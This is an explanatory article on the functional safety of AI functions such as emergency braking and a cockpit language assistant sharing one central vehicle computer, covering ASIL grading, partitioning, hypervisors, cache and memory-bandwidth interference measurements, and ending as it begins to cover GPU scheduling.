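# Safety and assurance of AI functions on a shared central vehicle computer

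## What a central vehicle computer is and what changes when AI runs on it

A central vehicle computer is a high-performance computer (HPC) that runs many functions carmakers formerly spread across separate electronic control units (ECUs). An ECU is a small computer dedicated to one or a few functions, such as the wipers or the airbags. With a central computer, emergency braking, the displays, the door locks and the voice assistant may all run on the same hardware. A growing part of this software consists of learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The consequences of a failure range from annoyance to injury, depending on the program. Much of the safety work on a central computer goes into preventing software such as a music player or chatbot from interfering with the brakes. The rest goes into determining whether the AI that triggers braking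 is good enough.

### From control units to central computers

For decades, carmakers added a new electronic control unit (ECU) for each new function. Traditional designs ended up with more than 100 ECUs, according to *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a review of 21 studies. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) credits this arrangement with a mature design approach and a long record in ordinary cars, but lists heavy wiring, difficult upgrades and poor scaling as drawbacks.

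Carmakers first grouped the ECUs into domains, such as the powertrain, the cabin and driver assistance, and used a domain controller to coordinate each one. This made the software better organized but left most of the ECUs in place, and functions that spanned two domains still needed complicated network traffic between those domains.

In the current step, a few central computers hold most of the logic. Zonal controllers, placed around the car by location, collect signals from nearby sensors and motors and pass them on over a fast network. A sensor in the left rear door then needs only a short cable to the left rear zonal controller, whichever function uses its signal.

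Shorter cables save weight and money. NXP (2026), a Dutch chipmaker, estimates that total cost of ownership could fall by up to 20% through fewer hardware modules and savings on wiring and software. NXP sells the chip meant to produce this saving, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit.

Computing power is probably the stronger reason. Camera-based driver assistance outgrew the microcontrollers in ordinary ECUs, and Mauser and colleagues found that driver assistance, electric powertrains and cabin displays are the three strongest drivers of new software designs. The industry's common software platforms show the same shift. AUTOSAR introduced its Classic platform for microcontrollers in 2003 and added the Adaptive platform for larger processors in 2017. Both remain in use, often in the same car.

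A central computer is also much easier to update over the air than dozens of control units from different suppliers, each with its own tools. And carmakers want to write the software that customers notice. They had begun to do so on domain controllers, and a central computer lets them do it for most of the vehicle.

### A chip in production

The D19, a large SUV from the Chinese carmaker Leapmotor, has a central computer built around two Qualcomm SA8797P chips. Qualcomm (2026) presented the computer in January as the first of its kind to enter mass production. Leapmotor built its 50,000th D19 on 19 November, according to Monika (2026).

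The SA8797P is a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that combines processor cores, a graphics processor, an AI accelerator and memory controllers. The product page for the driving version, Qualcomm's *QAM8797P*, lists the main parts. General-purpose cores run ordinary programs, a neural processing unit (NPU) runs neural networks, and an image processor prepares images from up to 20 cameras. A safety island, a small controller set apart from the rest, supports functions with the strictest safety requirements. The graphics processor draws the displays and can also do perception work, so it may be rendering a map while helping to detect pedestrians.

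In the D19, this hardware runs the cockpit, driver assistance, the gateway between the car's networks, and body functions such as lights, climate, doors and windows. The cockpit side can support eight displays. The driver-assistance side takes input from up to 13 cameras, along with lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Qualcomm describes a large AI model for the cockpit running in parallel with a vision-language-action model for driver assistance. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and language into driving actions.

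The two models may not share a chip. In *Leapmotor D19 flagship SUV surfaces with dual Snapdragon 8797 chips* (2025), published before the launch, Inside China Auto expected one chip to serve the cockpit and the other to serve driver assistance. Under that plan, the D19's AI functions would share a box, a power supply and a gateway, but the heaviest programs would run on separate chips. Other vehicles already use one chip for both areas. Qualcomm (2026) counted eight vehicle programmes in mass production with Snapdragon Ride Flex, which runs cockpit and driver assistance together. By May, Qualcomm (2026) was reporting that the two areas had begun to merge into a single domain in many new cars.

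The development version of NVIDIA's competing chip, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 14 Arm processor cores, a large graphics processor that does most of the AI work, separate accelerators for vision and optical flow, and 64 GB of memory (NVIDIA, 2025). The cores, graphics processor, and accelerators all share this memory, which can move 273 GB per second. *NVIDIA DRIVE Thor Strikes AI Performance Balance* (Kani), published when NVIDIA announced the chip, explains that a carmaker can give all of the chip's computing power to automated driving or divide it between driving and the cabin.

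Some central chips are not built for large AI models. NXP's S32N7 has 20 Arm cores and a modest NPU, and it can host eight domains that used to have their own hardware, including propulsion, chassis and body control. *NXP Makes Its CES Reveal* (Hertz, 2026) places the chip between the big driving and cockpit computers and the motors and valves that move the car. *NXP puts AI at the vehicle core* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Bosch is running control-unit samples with the chip and that production vehicles should follow from 2027. So a car built in the next few years may well have two or three "central" computers, all running AI.

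### The running example

In a car with camera-based automatic emergency braking, for example, the camera sends 30 pictures a second to the central computer. A neural network on the AI accelerator marks the people and vehicles in each picture and estimates how far away they are. A second program follows these objects from picture to picture and works out how soon the car would reach them. If the time is too short and the driver does nothing, the computer sends a braking request through the vehicle network to the brakes' own control unit.

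The same chip also runs a cockpit assistant, a language model that answers spoken questions and finds restaurants. The car is imaginary, but Bosch offers a platform that combines assisted driving and voice assistance in one high-performance computer.

The assistant shares memory bandwidth with the camera network and can use a large part of it. NVIDIA supports language models of about 8 billion parameters on Thor. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up roughly 4 GB, and the chip has to read nearly all of it from memory to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). At 20 tokens a second, the assistant uses 80 GB per second, or 29% of Thor's maximum memory bandwidth. With no limit on its speed, it could in principle use all of the bandwidth at about 68 tokens a second.

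A delay in braking lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second. Suppose it would have stopped just short of a pedestrian, braking at 9 m/s². If the braking request comes a tenth of a second late, the car reaches the pedestrian with 1.4 m of braking still to do, at a speed of √(2 × 9 × 1.4), or about 5 m/s (18 km/h).

### Safety grades and the AI functions that carry them

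ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades the rigour a function requires by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). QM, for "quality management", ranks below ASIL A and covers functions that need no safety measures beyond ordinary good engineering.

To find the grade, engineers pair each way in which a function could misbehave with a driving situation, then rate the pair on three scales:

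- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are likely to kill.
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the car is in that situation. E4 means more than about a tenth of driving time. How often the function fails plays no part in it.
- Controllability runs from C1, where nearly everyone involved could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten could.

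The standard gives the result in a table, which matches the sum of the three class numbers. S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10, which is ASIL D. A sum of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

The emergency brake can fail by braking when it shouldn't or by not braking when it should, and the two failures can get different ASILs. If it brakes at full force for no reason on a motorway, with a lorry close behind, a carmaker might rate the event S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If a separate limit allows only a short, mild pulse of unwanted braking, the same event might drop to S2 and C2, which gives ASIL B. If the brake instead stays off when a pedestrian steps out and the driver is looking away, the rating might be S3, E2 and C3, since such moments are rare, and that also gives ASIL B. Another team could argue that many drivers would still look up in time and choose C2,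 which gives ASIL A. These ratings are illustrative, but assigning them does require judgement.

Each hazard has a grade, and any software that could cause the hazard inherits that grade. Perception software or a language model therefore has no grade of its own. In practice, the AI functions on a central computer tend to be graded as follows.

| AI function | What it does | Usual grade |
|---|---|---|
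| Perception | Finds people, vehicles and lanes in sensor data | Often ASIL B, sometimes higher where no second sensor checks it |
| Planning | Chooses a path and speed | ASIL B to D, since its output steers and brakes the car |
| End-to-end driving | Goes from camera images to a path or driving action in one network | Same hazards as planning; carmakers usually place the highest grade on simpler checks around the network |
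| Driver monitoring | Judges from a cabin camera whether the driver is attentive | QM if it only gives a drowsiness warning, up to ASIL B if a driving function depends on it |
| Cockpit assistant | Answers questions, sets navigation and climate | QM, as long as it cannot command anything dangerous |

The condition in the last row matters because an assistant that may open doors or change the driving mode can cause the hazards associated with those functions. On a computer like the D19's, those functions are readily accessible.

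Hardware that runs functions of different grades together has mixed criticality. Moyer reported in *Qualcomm Integrates Cockpit, ADAS* that Ride Flex combines QM, ASIL B and ASIL D work on one chip. ISO 26262 permits this if the carmaker shows freedom from interference, meaning that no failure can cascade from one element to another and violate a safety requirement. Otherwise, everything on the shared hardware has to meet the highest grade present. In the running example, the carmaker would have to develop a chatbot to the standard of an emergency brake, which nobody knows how to do. The usual solution is to divide the chip into partitions, which are sets of programs and resources that hardware or system software keeps apart. This is often done with the help of a hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one chip.

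### Three causes of harm and the standards for them

In the running example, the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian for quite different reasons, which a bystander could not tell apart.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a flipped memory cell, a loose wire, or a programming error that lets the assistant take so much memory bandwidth that the camera network finishes late. It requires disciplined development to guard against design errors, and limits on random hardware failures. At ASIL D, the usual target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation.

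A network can also miss a person in a dark coat in heavy rain when everything works as designed. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit in specification or performance that can cause harm without any fault. ISO 21448 covers such insufficiencies, along with foreseeable misuse, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The risk depends heavily on the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the function is designed to work. For learned components, functional insufficiencies are often a larger concern than faults. If a network misses one pedestrian in a thousand because of such a limit, running it on flawless ASIL D hardware will not reduce that rate.

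The third possibility is an attack. An attacker could reach the assistant through its internet connection, break out of its partition and alter the braking function's memory, or stick a pattern on a road sign that misleads the camera network. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the engineering work against such threats over the life of the vehicle. Consolidation makes this work more important because the programs with the most outside connections now run on the same computer as the programs that control the brakes.

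AI does not fit neatly into one of these categories. If a network misses cyclists because annotators labelled them badly, it is hard to say whether the failure is a development error or a performance limit. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers both, addressing insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. It also describes properties that a carmaker can use to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. ISO/SAE 21434 still covers attacks.

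ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses to publish guidance before a full standard is ready, and ISO already lists it for revision. It focuses on machine learning in general and omits the details of particular methods, including deep neural networks. A carmaker that uses a neural network to process camera images can therefore take a framework from it but must work out the technical details itself.

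### What consolidation takes away

Running emergency braking on its own separate computer provides some protections that nobody has to design. When the function moves to a central computer, engineers have to recreate those protections and prove that they work.

The most obvious is physical separation. In an older car, the braking unit had its own processor, memory and power supply, so a crash in the infotainment unit could affect it only through messages on the network. On a shared chip, a failed voltage supply or local overheating can disable both functions. Chipmakers restore some of this separation within the chip. On the S32N7, engineers use software to assign cores, memory and connections to each function, and the hardware enforces the boundaries. Thor has a safety island with its own power rail and clocks, which NVIDIA provides to make the island as independent as possible from the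 rest of the chip. The island is still less independent than a separate unit would be, and NVIDIA's robotics version of the platform also adds a safety microcontroller outside the chip.

Sharing a chip also makes timing less predictable. A microcontroller with one job repeats the same short schedule for years, so engineers can measure its longest running time with some confidence. On a shared chip, the camera network's running time depends on what other programs are doing, such as handling a passenger's request for a restaurant. Qualcomm advertises that its chip runs many applications at once "without performance degradation", but a carmaker would need measurements with its own programs to support that claim. Engineers can make timing predictable again. Mauser and colleagues found that private memory and cache areas help, but that assigning each program to fixed cores in advance gives up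 part of the speed that parallel work would bring. Such reservations reduce the gain in computing power that was one of the main reasons to consolidate.

Finally, a central computer combines work from many companies, whereas a single supplier used to be responsible for each control unit. That supplier chose the chip, wrote the software, tested the two together and delivered the result with its safety evidence. For Thor, NVIDIA's *Take It for a Spin* names Continental, Desay SV, Lenovo, Magna and Quanta as makers of production systems, and DeepRoute.ai, Nuro, WeRide and ZYT among the companies with driving software for it. The cockpit assistant may come from yet another firm. Even the companies that build on the computer cannot program some parts of it. In the development kit, customers can program the main cores and the graphics processor, but the safety island runs only NVIDIA's firmware,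 according to a list in the forum thread *Does Drive AGX Thor supports user-programmable R-Cores*. The forum user arqam.gadit wrote the list, and an NVIDIA respondent accepted it.

Each supplier can show that its part is sound under certain conditions, called assumptions of use. For example, the camera network meets its deadline if it gets a certain share of memory bandwidth. Only the carmaker knows what else is on the chip, so the carmaker has to check that the assistant leaves that share free, and check again when an update makes the assistant larger.

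## Separating programs that share processor cores and memory

Freedom from interference has to protect the emergency brake from the cockpit assistant, but not the other way round. ISO 26262 protects programs with a higher ASIL from programs with a lower one, as AUTOSAR (2024) explains in its overview of safety mechanisms. The standard therefore allows a crash of the braking software to crash the assistant as well.

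Engineers can keep the two programs' data apart quite reliably, but preventing one program from slowing the other is much harder because both use the same caches and main memory.

### Three kinds of interference

ISO 26262 distinguishes interference through memory, through timing and execution, and through the exchange of information, according to *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a white paper from the development-tool maker TASKING.

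In memory interference, one program corrupts another's data or reads a value while another program is halfway through changing it. For example, a bug might cause the assistant to write the end of a long answer past its own buffer and into the tracking program's list of nearby objects. If this changes the stored distance to a pedestrian from 12 m to 120 m, the tracking program does not request braking.

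Timing and execution faults include deadlocks, in which two programs each wait for something the other holds, and incorrect allocation of processor time. For example, a burst of speech processing could keep the cores busy and delay the list of detected objects by 60 ms. The list would still be correct, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would move another 0.8 m during the delay.

Messages between programs can also get lost, repeated, delayed, reordered or altered. For example, the cockpit software might flood the gateway's queue with navigation data until the queue drops a braking request. The sender can add a counter and a checksum to each message, a technique that AUTOSAR calls end-to-end protection. The brakes' control unit can then detect that a message is missing or damaged, but it cannot restore the content.

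### Keeping programs out of each other's memory

The basic tool against memory interference is the memory management unit (MMU), a circuit between each processor core and the memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the MMU translates into physical addresses using a table. The operating system keeps a separate table for each program, listing only the blocks of memory, usually 4 KB each, that the program may use and whether it may read, write or execute them. If the assistant tries to write to an address that isn't in its table, the MMU blocks the write, so the object list stays intact. The MMU also raises an exception, and the operating system can then stop the assistant.

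A core's MMU checks only that core's accesses. AUTOSAR warns that the simpler protection units in microcontrollers likewise don't check accesses by other cores or by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through a core. Much of the heavy traffic on a central computer uses DMA, since the image processor, the AI accelerator and the graphics processor all fetch their own data. If the assistant gave the accelerator the wrong output address, the accelerator could overwrite the object list, and no core's MMU would block it.

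Chips that run mixed-criticality software therefore also need MMUs for their devices. Arm's version is the System MMU (SMMU), which translates and checks the addresses that devices use. If its translation tables are correct, an accelerator job that the assistant started can reach only the assistant's memory.

Both are vulnerable through their tables, which software in the processor's privileged mode can change. A fault in the operating system's kernel or in a hypervisor can therefore undo the separation. AUTOSAR's Classic platform also lets engineers mark an application as trusted, which exempts it from memory partitioning. Programs inside the same partition can still corrupt each other's data. Partitioning also slows programs somewhat, and the slowdown grows with the number of switches between partitions per second.

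### Dividing processor time

By default, an operating system moves programs between cores as the load changes, so the assistant may end up on the core that the tracking program needs next. Static core allocation prevents this by assigning cores at design time, for example cores 0 to 3 to driving functions only and the rest to the cockpit. Several of the studies that Mauser and colleagues reviewed suggest grouping programs by criticality in this way. However, the driving cores may then sit idle while the cockpit cores are overloaded. Some of the studies propose changing the allocation with the driving situation, which wastes less capacity, but a carmaker would probably need separate timing evidence for each allocation.

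When functions of different grades have to share a core, AUTOSAR's Classic operating system limits how long each task may run, how long it may hold shared resources, and how soon it may start again. Checking only for missed deadlines would not be enough, because a different task may have caused the delay.

A watchdog manager can also check from outside whether programs keep to their schedule. Programs report when they reach certain checkpoints, and the manager compares these reports with preset limits. One mode, deadline supervision, measures the time between two checkpoints. AUTOSAR notes that the manager calculates this time only when the second report arrives, so this mode never detects a program that hangs between the two. Another mode, alive supervision, counts how often a program reports and can catch that case. The manager's strongest reaction is to reset the processor, which on a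 central computer would also interrupt every healthy function running on it.

### Hypervisors and containers

A hypervisor gives each operating system its own virtual machine and adds a second layer of address translation. The cockpit's Linux manages the translation tables for its own programs, but the hypervisor's tables determine which physical memory Linux can reach. Even if the cockpit's kernel crashes or an attacker takes it over, it cannot write to the driving partition's memory.

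A type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, whereas a type 2 hypervisor runs on a host operating system, and a crash of that host can take down every virtual machine. Mauser and colleagues found that type 1 is described in the literature as more efficient and as providing the strongest freedom from interference, which makes it the natural choice for a computer that controls the brakes. They also found that guest operating systems run faster with paravirtualization, in which engineers modify the guest to call the hypervisor directly, than with full virtualization, which imitates real hardware in software so that the guest can run unchanged.

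Virtual machines that share a hypervisor can still interfere with each other. Two that use the same storage or display often depend on one driver, and if that driver stalls, both have to wait. A fault in the hypervisor can affect every virtual machine, so its developers have to meet the highest safety grade required of any function that depends on it.

Containers are a lighter alternative. All containers on a computer share one operating system kernel, but each has a restricted view of the system. In Linux, namespaces determine which files, devices and network connections the programs in a container can see. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and memory they can use.

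Red Hat's *Pioneering efficient automotive mixed-criticality software design*, a 2025 brochure for a joint project with the software supplier Vector, describes running ASIL B driving functions and QM programs on a single Linux kernel, with the QM programs in a container. In the demonstration, a load generator runs beside a driver-assistance application on a Qualcomm chip. The generator affects the application when both run in the safety partition, but has no effect when it runs in the QM container. The brochure gives no timing figures and does not say how much memory traffic the generator produces. Vector rates its own middleware for uses up to ASIL D, but the combination is limited to ASIL B because the shared kernel supports nothing higher.

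The separation between programs then depends on the kernel. *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, from the Linux Foundation's ELISA project on using Linux in safety applications, describes how external hardware can divert a core from its current program with an interrupt. An interrupt from the assistant's network connection could therefore run kernel code on a core that was processing camera images, and a bug in that code could damage data inside or outside the container.

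Red Hat addresses this with several layers of evidence. The company qualifies to ASIL B the kernel code that safety applications use, removes unneeded code, and analyses the rest for interference. Partners who add their own drivers must certify them to ASIL B or higher. Testers send large numbers of malformed requests to every system call (a program's request to the kernel) that the QM side can use. They also measure delays on the safety side while a Linux test suite stresses the QM side. A hardware watchdog outside the system is the last safeguard. This is a serious programme for memory interference, but it is weaker on timing because the test suite exercises system calls and is not designed to saturate the memory.

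Red Hat sells the operating system and Vector sells the middleware, so both gain if carmakers do without a separate hypervisor. BlackBerry QNX and other hypervisor vendors have the opposite interest. Two of the six reviewers, including Mauser, work for the truck maker Daimler Truck, and the other four work at the Technical University of Munich. None of the six sells any of these products, but they noted that the industry publishes too little data to validate recent designs.

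Marketing overstates the difference between the two positions. Red Hat itself recommends virtual machines where a carmaker needs strong hardware-based isolation or must run older or non-Linux software. In the designs that Mauser and colleagues reviewed, containers typically run on a hypervisor. For the running example, it is probably safer to separate the driving functions from the cockpit with a type 1 hypervisor, and to run the assistant and other apps in containers inside the cockpit partition. A type 1 hypervisor is usually much smaller than the Linux kernel, so less code could fail in a way that affects both sides.

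### Passing data in one direction

Complete separation is rarely possible. For example, the cockpit display may need to show a pedestrian that the camera network has detected, so data has to cross between partitions.

Mauser and colleagues describe, among other designs, a one-way "data container", a shared area of memory unrelated to Linux containers. The driving partition can write to it, but the cockpit can only read it. The MMU enforces this, so even a compromised assistant cannot change the object list.

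The reader can still disrupt the writer if the design makes the writer wait. With an ordinary lock, the tracking program would have to pause whenever the display software was reading the list, and if the display software crashed during a read, the list could stay locked permanently. A common remedy is to keep two copies. The tracking program fills one while the display software reads the other, and the display software uses a version number to check whether the data changed during the read. A checksum can reveal damaged data.

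One-way exchange works only for information. If the driver asks the assistant to switch on the cruise control, a command has to travel the other way, and the driving partition needs its own rules for accepting it. Messages that leave the chip also need protection on the vehicle network. Mauser and colleagues describe two methods, reserving bandwidth for important messages and giving them fixed time slots. Fixed slots produce shorter delays, and one of the reviewed studies recommends using both methods.

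### Why separated programs still slow each other down

The tracking program and the assistant's speech software can compete for cache space even if they run on different cores, in different virtual machines, with no data in common. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Each core usually has one or two private caches, a group of cores shares a larger one, and all of them use the same main memory. When the speech software loads data into the shared cache, the cache discards older data to make room, which may include the tracking program's data. The tracking program then has to fetch that data from main memory again, where its request may queue behind the assistant's requests. The MMUs do not prevent this because neither program has accessed a forbidden address.

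The more of its time a program spends waiting for memory, the more other programs can delay it. Suppose a task has to finish every 10 ms. When it runs alone on the chip, it computes for 3 ms and waits for memory for 3 ms, so it takes 6 ms. If other programs double its waiting time, it takes 3 + 6 = 9 ms and still meets the deadline. If they triple it, the task takes 3 + 9 = 12 ms and misses the deadline.

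A task's slowdown factor is its running time beside other tasks divided by its running time alone on the same share of the hardware. In the example, the factor is 1.5 when waits double and 2 when they triple. The task can tolerate a factor of at most 10/6, or about 1.67. A program that spends all its time computing would finish after 6 ms regardless of how other programs used the memory.

### Measurements on three Arm chips

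Chipmakers offer a partial remedy called cache partitioning, which reserves part of the shared cache for each program. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, measured how well it works. In many recent Arm chips, the DynamIQ Shared Unit connects a cluster of up to eight cores and contains their shared cache.

A cache resembles a table. The address of a piece of data determines its row, called a set, and the data can go into any of the columns, called ways. The DynamIQ unit can reserve ways in groups of four, so a cache with 16 ways can have four partitions. Alternatively, the operating system or hypervisor can reserve sets in software by giving each program only blocks of memory whose addresses map to that program's sets.

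The team tested two Rockchip processors, the RK3568 and the larger RK3588, and NVIDIA's Orin, the predecessor of Thor. One core ran image-processing programs for tasks such as tracking objects or calculating depth from a pair of pictures. Another core ran a synthetic program that only read, wrote, modified or prefetched data, using between 8 KB and 8 MB of memory. Prefetching means loading data into the cache before a program needs it.

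Pradhan and colleagues found the following worst slowdown factors for the tracking program with larger pictures, both without partitioning and with half of the shared cache's ways reserved for each side.

| Interfering program | RK3568, no partitions | RK3568, half each | RK3588, no partitions | RK3588, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Modifies | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
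| Prefetches | 1.44 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Writes | 1.59 | 1.63 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The RK3588 did much better in this test. Its cores have private second-level caches, which the cores of the RK3568 lack, and its shared cache is six times as large. Partitioning helped against reads, modifications and prefetches. Reserving sets worked about as well as reserving ways, and neither method was consistently better.

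Partitioning did not help against continuous writing. The smaller cores on the Rockchip processors detect long runs of writes and send them past the cache straight to main memory. Programs then compete for main memory, and the protected program has less cache than before. When the tracking program had only a quarter of the RK3568's cache, its slowdown factor under writes rose to 2.8. A program that searches pictures for stable regions slowed by a factor of 6.2 without partitioning and 6.1 with three quarters of the cache to itself. After the researchers switched off the cache bypass for long writes, those factors fell to 2.2 and 1.72. The task in the example above would still miss its deadline, because its limit is 1.67.

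Cache partitioning can also shift interference from the cache to main memory. A program with less cache has to access main memory more often, so confining the assistant to a small part of the cache can increase its memory traffic.

On Orin, partitioning helped less than on the other chips. Orin has three clusters of four cores. Each cluster has its own 2 MB cache that engineers can partition, but all the clusters also share a 4 MB cache behind these, which the team's method could not divide. When the depth program and a reading program ran in the same cluster, the depth program slowed down more with a quarter or half of the cluster's cache reserved for it than with no partitioning. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the weak result to the undivided cache, where the two programs still compete.

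Putting the two programs in different clusters worked much better. The slowdown was too small to measure while the interfering program fitted into its own cluster's cache, and it stayed small when the program outgrew that cache. For the running example, this is a good reason to give the driving functions a whole cluster, even though it takes four of the chip's twelve cores away from everything else.

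Testing only with the heaviest load could miss the worst slowdown. In the study, the worst slowdown without partitions often occurred when the interfering program's data just about filled the shared cache. With more data, the interfering program itself had to wait for main memory and pushed the other program's data out of the cache less often.

The interfering programs were deliberately extreme, so ordinary software should usually interfere less. But they ran on only one processor core, and an assistant that runs on several cores and the graphics processor could load main memory more heavily.

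### Limiting memory bandwidth

Cache partitions leave main memory shared by all cores, so engineers can also limit each core's memory traffic. In bandwidth regulation, a core gets a budget of Q bytes for each period P. When it has used up the budget, it stops until the next period begins. With a budget of 1 MB and a period of 1 ms, the core averages at most 1 GB per second.

MemGuard is the best-known tool of this kind and works on ordinary chips. Processor cores contain counters for events such as fetching a block of data from main memory. MemGuard sets a core's counter to trigger an interrupt when the core uses up its budget. The interrupt starts a high-priority task that keeps the core busy without using memory. A timer refills the budget at the start of the next period.

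Such a limit can guarantee that the task with the 10 ms deadline finishes on time. The task needs 3 ms for computing and, without interference, 3 ms for fetching data from memory. Suppose the cockpit's cores triple every memory wait while they run, but MemGuard stops them after 0.6 ms of every millisecond. If the task starts at the beginning of one of these 1 ms periods, it has 4 ms without interference and 6 ms with interference before its deadline. In the worst case, it does all its computing, which needs no memory, during the 4 ms without interference and has only 1 ms left to fetch data at full speed. During the 6 ms with interference, it fetches at a third of that speed and completes the remaining 2 ms' worth of fetching just in time. If the cockpit's cores together fetch 10 GB per second while they run, this limit corresponds to a joint budget of 6 MB per millisecond.

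Short periods give finer control. A core can spend one budget of Q bytes at the end of a period and the next immediately afterwards, so up to 2Q bytes can arrive in one burst. With MemGuard's typical period of 1 ms, that hardly matters to a task with a deadline of 10 ms. Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *ETM²*, consider finer regulation useful for tasks that repeat every 100 µs or less. But short periods take up more processor time, because every refill interrupts the core.

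Researchers have since corrected their estimate of this overhead. The developers of a competing tool, MemPol, had reported that MemGuard slowed a test program by a factor of 1.79 with a period of 32 µs, and by 1.04 with a period of 1 ms. Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026), in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, repeated the test on the same type of board. They reproduced the 1.79 figure only when they used an old version of MemGuard, in which one core handled the timer for all the others, and ran the test program on that core. On a different core, the factor was 1.05. With the current version, which gives each core its own timer, it was 1.09. The budgets in this test were too large to run out, so the figures show only the slowdown caused by interrupts. Researchers from both projects took part in the reproduction, which makes the correction more credible.

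MemPol avoids the interrupts by using a separate processor, which reads the counters every few microseconds and stops a core through the chip's debug interface. But a core can exceed its budget between readings. Zuepke and colleagues also warn that production systems usually disable the debug interface because it can bypass kernel or hypervisor protection. Their own regulator uses the tracing hardware inside Arm cores, but they did not apply it to Orin, where the interrupt it needs is unavailable.

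Coarser control may be enough for many functions. In *ROSGuard*, Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues (2025) regulated programs on Orin at millisecond intervals, using only Linux and ROS 2, a common communication layer for robots. They report results comparable to those of more specialised tools. They consider complete isolation infeasible without a severe loss of performance, so a carmaker should expect to argue that any slowdown is bounded, rather than that there is none. *H-MBR* (2025) puts the regulation into the hypervisor, so it does not depend on the guest operating systems.

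### How large the budget can be

A limit in bytes per second says little about the delay a program can cause. Main memory consists of banks, which can work in parallel. Each bank is a grid of cells and can have only one row open at a time. If a request needs a different row, the bank has to close the current row and open the new one, which takes about 60 ns on the memory in many embedded chips. In the worst case, every request needs a different row in the same bank, and the memory delivers only one 64-byte block every 60 ns:

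64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1.07 GB per second

Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, call this the guaranteed bandwidth. They measured it at 1.04 GB per second on Orin, about 0.5% of the 204.8 GB per second peak. Guaranteed bandwidth has barely changed over several generations of memory because newer memory gains most of its speed from additional banks.

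The team then ran a test program on one core while three other cores attacked its access to memory. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the attackers slowed the program by a factor of 88 when they wrote to a single memory bank, while using less than 440 MB per second of bandwidth. Of the attacks they tried, reading from all the banks used the most bandwidth and slowed the program least. A regulator that counts only bytes would therefore restrict the less harmful traffic first.

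Such a regulator must set a very low limit to be safe in the worst case. On a simulated chip with eight banks, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit the three less important cores to 53 MB per second in total to keep the protected program's slowdown at around 10%. They then designed a regulator that applies the same limit to each bank separately, so traffic spread evenly over the eight banks can reach 8 × 53 = 424 MB per second. Compared with the single limit, ordinary programs ran 5.74 times as fast on average, while the protected program's worst slowdown factor rose from 1.1 to 1.13.

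The circuit would add less than 0.5% to the chip's area and reduce its maximum clock speed by 3%. A chipmaker would have to build it in, because carmakers cannot add it to an existing chip.

The assistant in the running example reads 80 GB per second at 20 tokens per second, far more than any budget based on the worst case would allow. A language model reads its parameters in long sequences that spread over many banks, and on Orin a complicated formula distributes addresses among 256 banks. An ordinary bug is therefore unlikely to direct all the traffic to one bank. If the budget only has to protect against faults, a carmaker could probably justify a much larger one based on measurements with the real programs. This argument would not hold against an attacker who controls the assistant and chooses addresses deliberately.

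### Arm's built-in partitioning

Arm's Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM) moves this kind of control into hardware. Each memory request carries its partition's number. Caches and memory controllers can then apply a separate limit to each partition without interrupting the cores.

In May 2025, *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) reported that no off-the-shelf platform yet supported MPAM. In a study separate from their DynamIQ work, Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) then carried out the first practical evaluation of it on an off-the-shelf board, the Radxa Orion O6. MPAM reduced interference, but it often behaved differently from what they expected based on the specification.

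Software support is also recent. In *arm_mpam*, Horgan (2026) presented a set of Linux changes in February as the remaining part needed to control MPAM from ordinary programs. The Linux kernel's change log lists such an interface, along with workarounds for errors in existing chips. A later entry concerns NVIDIA's T241 server chip, where the setting for a program's minimum bandwidth can affect the speed the program reaches even when nothing else is competing for memory. A carmaker that relies on MPAM will therefore have to measure the effect of each setting on the chip it intends to use.

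MPAM can cover more of the chip than MemGuard. MemGuard counts the traffic of processor cores and stops those cores, but much of the assistant's traffic comes from the AI accelerator or the graphics processor. The Arm specification chapter *Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring* describes how the SMMU attaches partition numbers to requests from devices as well. If the memory controller supports limits for those numbers, the carmaker can restrict the assistant's traffic wherever it comes from.

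## Sharing the AI accelerator

Limiting the assistant's memory traffic does not control when the camera network runs. On NVIDIA's Thor, the graphics processor (GPU) does most of the AI work, so the two programs may share its computing circuits as well as its memory. Chipmakers design GPUs to finish as much work as possible per second, and they publish little about how a GPU schedules that work. Engineers therefore have fewer ways to ensure that every picture is analysed on time than they would on an ordinary processor core, and weaker evidence that it will be.

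### How a neural network runs on a GPU

A neural network is a series of operators, such as convolutions, additions and matrix multiplications. Each operator usually becomes one kernel, a small program that the GPU runs in thousands of threads at once. (A GPU kernel is unrelated to an operating system kernel.) A program on a processor core puts the kernels into a queue called a stream. The GPU runs the kernels of one stream in order, but kernels from different streams can run at the same time.

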